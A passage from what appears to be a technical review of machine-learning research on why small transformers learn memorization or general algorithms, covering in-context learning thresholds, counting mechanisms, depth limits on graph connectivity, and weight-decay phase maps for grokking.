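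The time needed to learn copying is proportional to the context length N, because a longer context dilutes the attention on the matching item. The time needed to memorize K items grows roughly as K^0.7, which Nguyen and Reddy measured in separate feed-forward networks. The two times are equal at the boundary, so the critical number of items should grow as N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. The measured exponent in the full one-layer transformer was 1.41. Doubling the context length therefore multiplies the critical number by about 2.7. A shortage of memory can't explain the boundary in this network, because it changed strategy at around 10,000 items although its feed-forward part could memorize up to 50,000.

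The race also explains why networks trained with different random seeds can learn different solutions near the threshold. The time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on the starting value of β, so small random differences can determine whether a network learns to copy. In about 250 runs close to the threshold, most networks learned to copy fairly early or not at all.

Gibson and colleagues tested the same idea on Markov chains by changing how fast the network learns each competing solution. When they reduced the gradient that trains the first layer to attend to the previous state, K₁* roughly doubled. This intervention changed neither the data nor what the network could compute, so it is strong evidence that speed matters. When they instead gave the network the identity of the chain, which makes memorizing much faster, K₁* rose about tenfold. This result also fits the race, but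 it isolates the effect of speed less well because supplying the identity also removes part of the retrieval the network has to do.

Musat and colleagues, who also mapped the effect of starting weights, calculated how much of the learning signal remains after the memorizing circuit has formed. Their theorem concerns the same task, supplying a token's partner, in a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer. Here, common tokens have a usual partner, which the network can memorize. A fraction f_r of the questions involve rare tokens that never recur, and among the rest, a fraction f_v have an unusual partner in the current sequence. Once the network has memorized the usual partners, the average gradient for in-context learning is multiplied by

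f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

If both fractions are 0.1, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The network already answers the other 81% of questions correctly from memory, so they contribute almost nothing to learning the induction head. If both fractions are 0.01, only 2% of the gradient remains. The formula is exact only in the limit where the memorizing circuit is completely confident and the vocabulary is very large.

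A second theorem in the same paper shows that if the relevant pair of tokens appears b times in a long context instead of once, the gradient for in-context learning is about b times as large. Two training sets with the same number of tasks can therefore favour different strategies, depending on how often they contain rare tokens, unusual pairings and repetition.

### A limit on memory

Capacity still matters for what happens later. Above K₁*, Gibson and colleagues' networks learned bigram inference, but many of them eventually replaced it with bigram retrieval. The time this took grew rapidly with the number of chains K, roughly in proportion to

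1/(K₂* − K)^γ

with γ close to 2 and K₂* close to 7,000. By this formula, bigram inference would last about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, since the distance to the threshold halves from 6,000 to 3,000. Above K₂*, the network should never return to retrieval.

K₂* has to be extrapolated, because no finite experiment can confirm that a network would never switch. A second estimate of the limit, based on the share of chains that networks memorized, was about 5,000.

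In the simplified model of the task recognition head, the part that turns the averaged list into probabilities accounted for most of the limit. Removing one hidden layer from it cut the threshold to a tenth, while adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs of states made almost no difference, so the network can apparently recognize more chains than it can recall accurately.

So the race explains whether a network learns to infer at all, and the capacity limit explains whether it continues to. The threshold of Raventós and colleagues is probably a boundary more like K₂*, because they defined it by whether further training leads back to memorization.

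### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe both boundaries with a single formula that doesn't mention circuits. They treat a network as if it were weighing two hypotheses, a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one, according to how well each explains the training data and how simple each is. After t training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

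η = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔC is the memorizing predictor's complexity raised to a power β, minus the generalizing predictor's complexity raised to the same power. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, so the memorizing predictor becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. They set the constants α, β and γ by fitting the formula to trained networks (these are unrelated to the α, β and γ above). Early in training, the difference in complexity matters more, so the simpler, generalizing predictor has the higher odds. As t grows, the difference in loss matters increasingly. The boundary is where η = 0.

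The researchers compared this with networks trained on linear regression, on labelled items like those of Nguyen and Reddy, and on a simpler version of the Markov task in which the order of the states doesn't matter. They mapped the networks' behaviour using a relative distance, which is 0 if a network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 if it matches the memorizing predictor. Across 72 maps, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression and 92% agreement for labelled items.

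Setting η to zero also gives the time at which memorizing takes over:

t* = (ΔC / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the extra complexity would make generalization last four times as long. More tasks also bring the two predictors' losses closer together, which delays the change further. As expected, the delay in the experiments grew faster than the number of tasks, though the last two networks changed over later than the formula predicted.

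The formula describes the maps compactly but doesn't explain some of their causes. Wider networks memorized more, and the formula fits this with a smaller value of β but doesn't derive it. The formula also has no term for the seed, so it can't explain why identical settings sometimes lead to opposite outcomes near a boundary. Finally, the boundary moved when Gibson and colleagues slowed down one circuit, even though neither predictor became more complex or less accurate. Refitting one of the constants might account for that change, but the race explanation predicts it directly.

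Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about very diverse data. Even with many tasks, their networks kept drifting slowly towards memorization, whereas the earlier result predicts movement only towards generalization. In their own formula, though, the delay before memorization can become infinite if the two predictors give nearly the same outputs. A very slow drift and a permanent solution look alike in a short training run, and whether a true upper threshold exists may well depend on the task and the network's capacity.

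### Why generalization can appear and then vanish

Together, these accounts explain transient generalization, in which a network learns to handle new tasks and later loses that ability while still improving on the training tasks. With 128 chains, Park and colleagues saw the error on new chains drop after about 600 steps and then rise again.

The general solution comes first because the time it takes to form hardly depends on the number of tasks, while memorizing takes longer the more tasks there are. Once a network can infer, it makes fewer errors on the training tasks, and memorizing slows further. Memorizing still continues, because retrieval is more accurate on familiar chains. If the network has enough capacity, retrieval eventually becomes the better strategy for the training data.

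That explains why memorization arrives, but a network could in principle keep both abilities. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, weight decay removes the older one. After the network has learned to copy, the loss is approximately

c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2

where w is again the strength of copying, λ is the strength of the weight decay and c₃ measures how much the network has yet to memorize. As c₃ shrinks, a large w brings less benefit at the same cost, so w falls and copying fades. Without weight decay, copying would persist. In their transformer, copying faded when the weight decay was stronger on the attention head than on the feed-forward part.

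Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found another reason: the two strategies can need the same component. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with a fixed label. The network saw two labelled images and then a third from one of the same two classes. It first learned to copy the label of the matching image. Later it switched to a strategy the researchers had not expected, in which it remembered each class's label but used it only if that label was in the context. Pure memorization, which would work without the label in the context, barely developed.

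To follow the change, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, so that copying gives the swapped label and memory gives the original one. The networks' answers shifted gradually from the swapped labels to the original ones. The second layer hardly changed during this shift, and putting its final weights into earlier versions of the network left the behaviour almost the same. In the first layer, however, heads that had attended to the previous token began to attend to their own position, and copying can't work without the previous token.

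The shared second layer also helped copying to develop. On data that only copying could solve, networks made little progress for a long time but learned quickly when the researchers gave them a finished second layer from an ordinary run. That layer might have kept traces of copying from earlier in training, so the researchers repeated the test with second layers from a network that had never been able to use copying. This worked only with layers saved between roughly 10 and 32 million training sequences. Earlier layers were not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialized.

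This conflicts with Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that memorizing and copying develop in largely independent parts, which may suit their one-layer network better than deeper ones. Gibson and colleagues' circuits for bigram inference and bigram retrieval also share a component, but in their case the shared component is the first layer's attention to the previous state, and the second layer changes.

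Singh and colleagues reasoned that copying would last if it were both faster to learn and just as accurate in the end. In their original data, the matching image in the context was usually a different drawing of the same character, which made copying harder. When they used an identical image instead, copying no longer faded in the small networks, and it showed no sign of fading in 12-layer transformers for as long as the researchers trained them.

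## Varying width, depth and attention design: which solutions an architecture permits

An algorithm can be missing from part of a map because the architecture can't express it or because training doesn't find it. Gibson and colleagues' one-layer networks, for example, didn't learn bigram inference, probably because they can't express it. Their two-layer networks can express it, but those trained on few chains learned to memorize instead.

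When a network fails to learn an algorithm, different data, different starting weights or a longer run may help, unless the architecture is the obstacle, in which case only a new architecture will.

Researchers can test whether an architecture can express an algorithm by choosing weights that implement it by hand. If the network then gets every answer right, the architecture can express the algorithm. Failing to find such weights doesn't show that none exist, which would take a mathematical proof. Researchers can also start training close to working weights and let every weight change. If the network keeps the algorithm, ordinary runs probably miss it because they start too far away. If the network drifts to another algorithm, the training loss favours that one even when training starts close to the first.

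### Two ways to count letters

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) combines hand-built weights with a large sweep. The networks solve the histogram task, which is to output how often each token in a sequence occurs in that sequence. For A B D D B B, the answer is 1 3 2 2 3 3.

Most of their networks have one layer and no information about positions, since order doesn't affect the counts. At each position, a mixing step takes a weighted sum of all the embeddings in the sequence and adds it to the position's own embedding. A feed-forward layer then turns the result into a count. The sizes that matter are the number of token types T, the embedding size d and the number of hidden neurons p in the feed-forward layer.

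In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens with one another, and the feed-forward layer only has to read off a total. Take an alphabet of four letters with the embeddings A = (1, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Put a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker with the embedding (1, 1, 1, 1), in front of the sequence. Let the attention weight between two tokens be the dot product of their embeddings, which is 1 for two equal letters, 0 for two different letters and 1 for a letter and the marker. For any B in A B D D B B, the mixing step collects the marker and all three Bs:

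(1, 1, 1, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 0, 0) = (1, 4, 1, 1)

Adding the position's own embedding gives (1, 5, 1, 1). A single hidden neuron sums the coordinates and subtracts T + 1 = 5, giving 8 − 5 = 3. For a D, the same steps give 7 − 5 = 2. The same neuron works for every letter because attention has already made the comparison.

In inventory-based counting, the mixing step gives every position the same weight, 1/6, whatever its token. The result is a list of how common each letter is:

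(1/6, 3/6, 0, 2/6)

Adding the embedding of a B gives (1/6, 9/6, 0, 2/6). The feed-forward layer has one hidden neuron per letter, which subtracts 1 from that letter's coordinate and sets negative results to zero. Only the B neuron has a nonzero output, 1/2, and multiplying it by the sequence length gives 3. The position's own embedding therefore determines which entry of the inventory is read. This algorithm doesn't need to compare tokens, but it requires at least T hidden neurons.

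### What softmax and a marker change

Behrens and colleagues studied three mixing designs. Linear mixing uses a learned table of weights that is the same for every input. Dot-product mixing is ordinary attention, and the third design adds the beginning-of-sequence marker to it. Each design came with and without softmax, a function that makes a position's attention weights positive and rescales them to add up to 1. When d is at least T, the following numbers of hidden neurons are enough for perfect accuracy:

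| Mixing design | Without softmax | With softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | T (inventory) | T (inventory) |
| Dot-product | 1 (relation) | T (inventory) |
| Dot-product with marker | 1 (relation) | 1 (relation) |

Dot-product attention without softmax can count by relations even with no marker. The hand-built solution adds the same extra component, a tag, to every letter's embedding. Matching letters get a slightly larger attention weight than others, so the total tag a position collects grows with the count. Earlier work with RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can compute, had suggested that a one-layer, one-head transformer needs the marker.

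The tag method fails with softmax because the attention weights always add up to 1, so every position collects exactly one tag's worth, whatever the count. A marker avoids this problem because it alone carries the signal, and its share of the attention falls as the number of matching letters rises. In the six-letter example, applying softmax to the same scores gives the marker a share of 0.26 for a letter that occurs once, 0.22 for two occurrences and 0.20 for three.

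The hand-built weights prove that these numbers of neurons are enough. The claim that softmax attention without a marker needs more than one neuron is less certain, because it rests on the argument about tags and a lack of successful training runs.

### The measured map

For the main sweep, Behrens and colleagues used 32 token types and sequences of length 10. For each of six designs, they trained five networks at every combination of 14 embedding sizes and 14 hidden sizes, all between 1 and 128, for a total of 5,880 networks.

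The results largely match the table. Networks with a marker came close to 100% accuracy whenever d was above 32, even with very few hidden neurons. Dot-product networks without softmax did about as well. Networks with softmax but no marker approached 100% only when both d and p were at least about 32, as inventory-based counting requires.

This map shows accuracy, so the algorithms are identified from the hand-built solutions and by inspecting individual networks. The clearest case of relation-based counting is a network with softmax, a marker, p = 2 and d = 45, which reached 99.9%. Its two hidden neurons can't hold a separate entry for each of 32 letters. The attention on the marker varied with the count, and when the researchers fed artificial mixtures to the feed-forward layer, its answer depended on the amount of marker and hardly at all on the other letters. Unlike in the hand-built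 version, matching letters received less attention than different ones, which should make the marker's share rise with the count instead of falling. The algorithm is otherwise the same. Behrens and colleagues chose this network as the best of all those with p = 2, so it shows that training can find this algorithm, but not how often it does.

A network with softmax, no marker and d = p = 32 scored 99.47%. It gave more attention to matching letters, as expected from relation-based counting, but its feed-forward layer responded mainly to the amount of the letter being counted, which suggests an inventory. Someone looking only at attention patterns would probably have misclassified this network.

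Where d and p are both at least 32, designs that can count by relations can also keep an inventory, and the map doesn't show which method they use. Behrens and colleagues examined the feed-forward layer's input weights to find out. In networks that could only use an inventory, 32 directions stood out, one for each letter. In the others, a single direction was often much stronger than the rest, but strength still dropped slightly after the next 32. These networks may combine both algorithms.

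Repeating the sweep with two layers gave broadly similar results. Perfect solutions appeared over a slightly wider range, and the two sweeps differed most near the edges of the successful regions.

### Solutions that exist but never appear

When d is smaller than T, the embeddings can't all be at right angles to each other, so each letter adds a little to the counts of others. Networks can tolerate some of this error because counts are whole numbers, so a total of 2.9 or 3.2 still rounds to 3.

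How much overlap between embeddings a model can tolerate depends on its design. If the embeddings overlap as little as geometry allows, the formulas of Behrens and colleagues give a minimum embedding dimension d of 29 on this task for linear mixing with 32 hidden neurons. For dot-product mixing without softmax, the minimum is 30 with one hidden neuron and 7 with 32. Embeddings with so little overlap are hard to find, though, and the smallest solution the researchers built for the 32-neuron dot-product model had d = 12.

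Multiplying the attention scores by a large factor before applying softmax brings the weights on non-matching letters close to zero, so seven or eight dimensions are enough for 32 letters. The smallest successful trained networks were close to this size.

With a marker and an even larger factor, Behrens and colleagues built a working solution with d = 4, but no trained network learned one. The architecture can therefore express a solution in a region where the map shows only failures. They suspect that the solution is hard to learn because it requires very high numerical precision. Similarly, on longer sequences of length 30, networks given the same amount of training were far less accurate than the hand-built weights.

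### Training from near a solution

In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) tested whether different solutions to the histogram task survive further training. They used an alphabet of 15 letters, sequences of length 15, and a one-layer transformer with softmax and position information but no marker.

They trained the networks rather than choosing the weights by hand, but fixed some weights at zero so that attention could depend either only on positions or only on tokens. Both versions reached about 99.9% accuracy. In the positional solution, the attention pattern was nearly the same for every sequence, and the feed-forward layer did the counting. In the semantic solution, identical tokens attended more to each other.

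The researchers then added a little noise, released the fixed weights and trained for another 100 passes through the data. Each network kept its attention pattern, and its weights moved only about 0.5 or 0.6, compared with about 160 during the original training. One architecture therefore has at least two solutions that persist when every weight is free to change. However, the second stage used plain gradient descent on small batches, while the first used Adam, and slow movement across a flat region of the loss could look like stability. The experiment also doesn't measure how often ordinary training would find each solution.

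Cui and colleagues used a simpler model to calculate when each kind of attention gives the lower loss. Each sequence in this model contains two tokens, each a random list of d numbers. A fixed target network mixes the two tokens, with a proportion ω of the mixing determined by position and the rest by content. A single attention layer is trained on n examples to reproduce this mixture. In the calculation, n and d grow together while their ratio α = n/d stays fixed.

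The training loss has two relevant minima: a positional solution, where attention depends partly on position, and a semantic solution, where it depends almost entirely on content. Over a sizeable range of ω, the positional solution has the lower loss until α reaches a critical value, above which the semantic solution does. This critical value rises with ω, because more data is then needed to detect the role of content. Gradient descent runs with d = 1,000, started at one solution or the other, agreed well with the calculation.

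Below the critical value, the learned attention does worse than a fixed table of mixing weights, which is the equivalent of linear mixing in the counting experiments. It overtakes the table only at or above that value, once it has learned to use content.

The derivation of the threshold formula assumes, without proof, that an iterative algorithm converges. The researchers also found the two minima by solving equations numerically, so they can't rule out a third with a lower loss. Most importantly, the threshold concerns only which minimum is lowest, and training may not reach that one. With d = 100 and random starting weights, Adam sometimes reached the positional solution, sometimes the semantic one and sometimes neither. With larger d, it found the semantic solution less often.

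Cui and colleagues observed two stable solutions in the transformer trained on the histogram task, but they have no theory of when each should appear. The threshold they calculated doesn't apply to that network.

### Activation functions and the shape of a boundary

Softmax can also determine how abrupt a boundary is. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared softmax attention with linear attention (dot-product attention without softmax). Their single-layer network had to output the previous token at every position, as a previous-token head does. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable after a given number of training examples.

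With softmax, attention stays uniform until about 300 examples and then jumps to the previous token. With linear attention, the layer contributes nothing at 20 examples and attends equally to all positions at 100. Its previous-token pattern begins to appear at about 300 and is sharp by 800. Both designs end up with the same mechanism, but a map of the solutions would show a sharp boundary for softmax and a broad zone of mixtures for linear attention.

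The calculation assumes attention is a combination of the uniform pattern and the previous-token pattern. It also describes the most probable network, whether or not an optimizer would reach it. Networks trained with Adam nevertheless went through the predicted stages.

The activation function of individual neurons can also affect which solution a network learns. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, studied recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and are a common model of brain activity. Networks with different activation functions solved the same tasks with qualitatively different circuits and behaved differently on inputs unlike their training data. In modular addition, however, both the Clock and the Pizza still appeared when Zhong and colleagues replaced ReLU with GeLU, so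 the effect of the activation function depends on the task or the type of network.

### Depth sets a limit, and data decides whether training reaches it

The best evidence on depth comes from a task where researchers can calculate exactly how much each layer adds. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to determine which points in a graph are connected by some path. The input is a table showing which pairs of points share an edge. Multiplying this table by itself shows which points are connected by longer paths. One attention layer in effect multiplies three copies of its input, so if the input covers paths of up to r steps, the output can cover paths of up to 3r.

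Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle every graph in which connected points are at most 3^L steps apart, and that any such network without negative weights fails on some graph with connected points 3^L + 1 steps apart. The limit is therefore 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. Trained networks had the same limit even though their weights could be negative. They were at least 99% accurate on pairs of points within the limit and unreliable beyond it.

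A network may still fail on problems well within its limit. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points, and the networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same type. But when the graphs were two separate chains of ten points, the networks got almost none completely right, although the longest path is 9 steps and two layers should be enough. They had learned the shortcut of predicting a connection between points that both have many edges.

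The network learns the shortcut from training graphs that exceed its limit. When two connected points are more than 9 steps apart, the network can't get the right answer by following paths but often can by using the shortcut, so training strengthens the shortcut. After Ye and colleagues removed these graphs from the training data, the same architecture learned to follow paths and succeeded on the chains.

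Removing too many graphs also caused problems. Training one-layer networks, which can cover 3 steps, on distances of up to 2 didn't prepare them for paths of length 3. When distances of 4 were allowed, they did poorly on both lengths. A limit of 3 worked best overall. The best training data therefore depends on depth. If layers are added while the data stays fixed, networks may switch from the shortcut to the algorithm simply because fewer graphs are out of reach.

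### When more layers or heads help the search

Extra depth can also make it harder for a network to learn a solution it can represent. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* includes a task in which each of 16 output bits depends on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits is odd or even. At a width of 128, one-layer transformers reliably solved the task, but 8- and 12-layer transformers did not solve it within 10,000 steps. The deeper networks could represent the one-layer solution by having their other layers add nothing, so the failure must come from training. The researchers suggest that stacking attention layers makes the right pattern harder to learn.

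They also showed directly that finding the attention pattern was the obstacle. When each output depended on 8 input bits instead of 3, a one-layer network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. After they added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Unlike starting near a complete solution, the bonus supplies only the attention pattern, so the network still has to learn the rest.

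Increasing the number of heads made the search for a pattern easier. With the total width fixed at 128, even 128 heads of size 1 learned the three-bit task quickly. Each head may search independently, so more heads would give more chances to find one.

In a second task, however, the network had to work out from the sequence which of many rules was generating it, then apply that rule to neighbouring cells. Heads of size 1 learned this much more slowly, probably because each head needs enough room to store information about the rule. Depth had the opposite effect to before. One layer wasn't enough, and each increase improved the results.

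The type of mixing involved a similar trade-off. MLP-Mixer, whose learned mixing doesn't depend on comparing tokens, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer. But it did worse than the transformer on the rule task, probably because it had to learn separately at each position which neighbours to use, while attention can apply one pattern throughout the sequence.

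## Varying weight decay and learning rate: when a general solution replaces memorization

Weight decay and the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, can affect which solution a network learns, even though they don't change what its architecture can express. This is because they influence which weights persist and how far training gets in a given number of steps. Most maps of these two settings use modular arithmetic, where a network can either memorize its training pairs or find a general method that also works for new pairs.

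### Why small weights can favour a general solution

A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by raising the logit of the right answer, which requires larger weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. They argue that weight decay shifts a network towards its more efficient circuits.

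A two-parameter example shows how this can lead to grokking. A general circuit has strength g and a memorizing circuit has strength m. On training examples, both circuits support the right answer, so its logit leads the others by 2g + m. On unseen examples, the memorizing circuit supports a wrong answer, so the lead is 2g − m. Weight decay penalizes g² + m².

| g | m | Lead on training examples | Penalty | Lead on unseen examples |
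|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 | −6 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 17 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 2.4 | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

A network that memorizes first starts in the top row. As it moves down the table, its lead on the training examples stays the same while the penalty falls to 7.2, the lowest possible value for a lead of 6. The lead on unseen examples changes sign when g passes 1.5, so accuracy on them jumps even though both parameters change smoothly. The jump is delayed because the general circuit is slower to learn. If both circuits were equally fast, the network would rely on the general one from the start. Nanda and colleagues describe a similar sequence in real networks, which first memorize, then form the general circuit, then remove the memorizing weights.

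Some memorization remains in the last row, but Varma and colleagues show that the less efficient circuit can vanish completely, depending on how fast a circuit's output grows when all its weights are scaled up.

The balance also depends on the amount of training data. A general circuit handles any new example, while a memorizing circuit needs extra weight for each one, so memorizing takes less weight when there is very little data. For example, if the memorizing circuit contributed 4m instead of m, the lowest weight decay penalty for a lead of 6 would be at g = 0.6 and m = 1.2, and the right answer would trail by 3.6 on unseen examples.

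Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that generalized did not. The researchers confirmed that the generalizing networks used the general circuit by checking that more than 95% of the size of their logits came from the trigonometric waves that Nanda and colleagues had found.

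They also reversed grokking. When they continued training networks that had generalized on only a small subset of the data, accuracy on the other pairs fell to almost zero if the subset was below a critical size. This size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. The two-parameter example gives the same result, because the best ratio of g to m is 2 to 1 for any positive weight decay. Close to the critical size, a network can end up between the two solutions. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, at least six finished with intermediate accuracy.

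The account is incomplete because networks sometimes grok without weight decay, although usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself similarly favours efficient circuits. Weight decay also doesn't favour the general solution on every task. In Nguyen and Reddy's model of in-context learning, it removes the copying circuit once the network has memorized the labels.

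Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, extends the comparison to a third outcome, in which the weights collapse. Each solution has a cost of

loss + λ × complexity

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Two solutions cost the same when λ equals the difference in their losses divided by the difference in their complexities. If the memorizing and general solutions fit the training data equally well, that value is zero, so any weight decay favours the simpler, general one. A collapsed network gives every answer the same probability. With 97 possible answers its loss is ln 97, or about 4.6. If the general solution had a loss of 0 and a complexity of 4, and the collapsed one a complexity of 0, collapse would be cheaper for any λ above about 1.1.

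Measured maps have both an upper and a lower limit on weight decay, although by this reasoning there should be only an upper one. The lower limit seems to depend largely on how long the networks train.

### The four-region map

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, introduced the map that most later studies follow. They sorted networks by whether accuracy passed 90% within 100,000 steps, first on the training data and then on held-out data:

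| Region | Fits the training data | Generalizes | Delay under 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Their simplest model learns an embedding for each number, adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. They varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay while keeping the embeddings' learning rate fixed. When the decoder learned fast, little weight decay led to memorization and too much led to confusion. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorization. Liu and colleagues explain these results by arguing that a decoder that learns much faster than the embeddings can memorize answers before the embeddings become organized. They found the same four regions with a transformer on addition modulo 53 and with a network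 that recognizes handwritten digits.

Liu and colleagues also used a readout of how the simple model generalizes. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will also answer 5 + 9 correctly. The readout is the share of all such equalities that hold. The accuracy they predicted from the embeddings closely matched the measured accuracy, but they drew the map from accuracy alone.

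The border between comprehension and grokking depends on how delay is defined. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses accuracy rather than a step count. It labels a run as comprehension if held-out accuracy is already at least 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%. Its maps also change greatly with problem size. As the modulus rises from 97 to 1,997, the memorization region shrinks and disappears while comprehension expands, and grokking appears mainly at intermediate sizes.

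### A theory of the boundaries and 7,560 networks

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derived where the boundaries should run and tested the result on a much finer grid. Their theory covers networks trained on squared error. Weight decay keeps pulling the outputs towards zero, so a small error remains even after the network classifies every training example correctly. For one pattern in the answers, such as a wave that depends on a + b, the missing share is

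2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where Λ measures how strongly changes in the weights can move the output along that pattern. The remaining error makes Λ grow, while weight decay shrinks it:

dΛ/dt = 2λ × (c / (Λ + 2λ) − Λ)

Here c measures how strongly the error drives growth. The network generalizes once Λ passes some threshold.

When weight decay λ is weak, each update moves the network from memorization toward a general solution by an amount roughly proportional to ηλ, where η is the learning rate. The number of updates before generalization should therefore be proportional to 1/(ηλ), so halving either setting should double it. For a fixed number of updates, the boundary between memorization and grokking should follow η ∝ 1/λ.

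Strong weight decay creates a different limit because Λ stops growing at √(λ² + c) − λ. If c is 1, Λ stops at 0.90 for λ = 0.1 but at only 0.41 for λ = 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the network with λ = 1 would never generalize. Still stronger weight decay prevents the network from fitting the training data, and a learning rate that is too high makes training unstable.

For the main test, Pracher and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on addition modulo 23. They combined 84 learning rates from 0.1 to 100 with 90 weight decays from 0.000005 to 0.002, both spaced logarithmically, and trained each combination for 24,000 updates. All 7,560 runs used the same starting weights and the same split into 368 training pairs and 161 held-out pairs. The resulting map covers both settings in fine detail but doesn't show how much its boundaries would move with another seed.

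Their labels differ from Liu and colleagues' four. They label a run grokking if both accuracies ended above 90%, with or without a delay, and memorization if only training accuracy did. Forgetting means training accuracy passed 90% and later fell below it, and the remaining runs count as not fitting. Runs memorized when the product ηλ was small and grokked when it was larger. Runs failed when weight decay or the learning rate was too high.

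The theory gets the arrangement of the regions right, but the researchers fitted the boundary positions to the map. They used four adjustable constants for the curve between memorization and grokking, and calibrated the limits for fitting and stability separately. The cutoff above which Λ can't reach its threshold follows from the curve's fit, but its value of 0.0007 coincides with the highest weight decay in that fit, so it isn't much of an independent prediction.

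The slope of the boundary is more informative. Under the simple inverse law, when weight decay is weak, increasing it tenfold should lower the required learning rate by a factor of 10. The measured factor was about 15, while the full fitted curve gives 8. The fitted curve also implies that Λ needs to grow by only 0.03% between the initial fit and generalization, but Pracher and colleagues caution that the fitted constants can't be used to determine how much Λ grew.

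Two other results support the theory better. In runs that generalized, the time at which held-out accuracy began to rise followed 1/(ηλ) across the grokking region. The law also held in 1,890 one-block transformers, although these violate an assumption of the theory. Separately, the researchers trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97. The two networks in each pair differed only in that, for the first 3,000 of 30,000 updates, an extra objective pushed one of them towards the response pattern of an already trained network. Those networks reached 50% held-out accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Early structure therefore speeds up generalization, though the objective changed many patterns at once, not just the one in the theory.

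### Thresholds in transformers

Verma varied weight decay in transformers with four layers, eight heads and a width of 128. The transformers learned addition modulo 97 from half of the pairs, with a learning rate of 0.001. The main sweep has 210 runs across 13 weight decays, with 10 to 30 seeds for each weight decay. The estimated weight decay threshold for generalization is 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.020. Generalization took 1,090 epochs (passes through the training data) at a weight decay of 0.1 and 83 epochs at 2.0. At a weight decay of 10, the network collapsed and all its attention heads had identical patterns.

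The threshold depends on the model as well as the task. A second set of 280 runs covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with two model sizes, seven weight decays and five seeds. The number of networks that generalized rose from 7 of 40 at a weight decay of 0.003 to all 40 at 0.07. The estimated threshold was 0.0077 for the smaller model and 0.0128 for the larger. Three designs without attention, with 70 runs each, had thresholds from 0.014 to 0.051. The upper limit also varied with model size. At a weight decay of 1.0, the smallest transformers (0.8 million parameters) reliably generalized, while those with 85 million parameters collapsed.

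Verma proposes that the lower threshold arises because the weights must shrink far enough before training ends. The formula is

λ_c = ln(100) / (η κ T)

where T is the length of training and κ is a constant estimated from how fast the weights shrink. With the κ from one run and T = 20,000, the threshold comes to 0.0124, inside the confidence interval. Estimates of κ from other seeds varied more than twofold. The formula also fails on the second set of runs. Those lasted 10,000 epochs, which should put the threshold near 0.025, three times the value measured for the smaller model.

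Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on two or three operations at once, also modulo 97. The sweep used six weight decays from 0 to 1.0 with three seeds each. Without weight decay, no network generalized within 50,000 to 250,000 steps. With it, all of them did. Xu places a change of regime near 0.3, where fast grokking gives way to slow. The average times for addition in the two-task networks suggest otherwise:

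| Weight decay | Steps to generalize | Weight decay × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |

If time were exactly proportional to 1/λ, the last column would be constant. It is nearly constant from 0.1 to 0.5, with no break at 0.3, but it clearly changes at 1.0. Doubling the weight decay from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced the time by much less than half, the reduction expected under 1/λ scaling.

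In these studies, networks generalize later as weight decay gets weaker, and the time they take is roughly inversely proportional to weight decay over part of the range. Verma fits this time with (λ − 0.0158)^−0.757, which becomes infinite at λ = 0.0158, but under the inverse law a network just below that threshold would only need longer to generalize. Training such networks for several times as long would show which is right.

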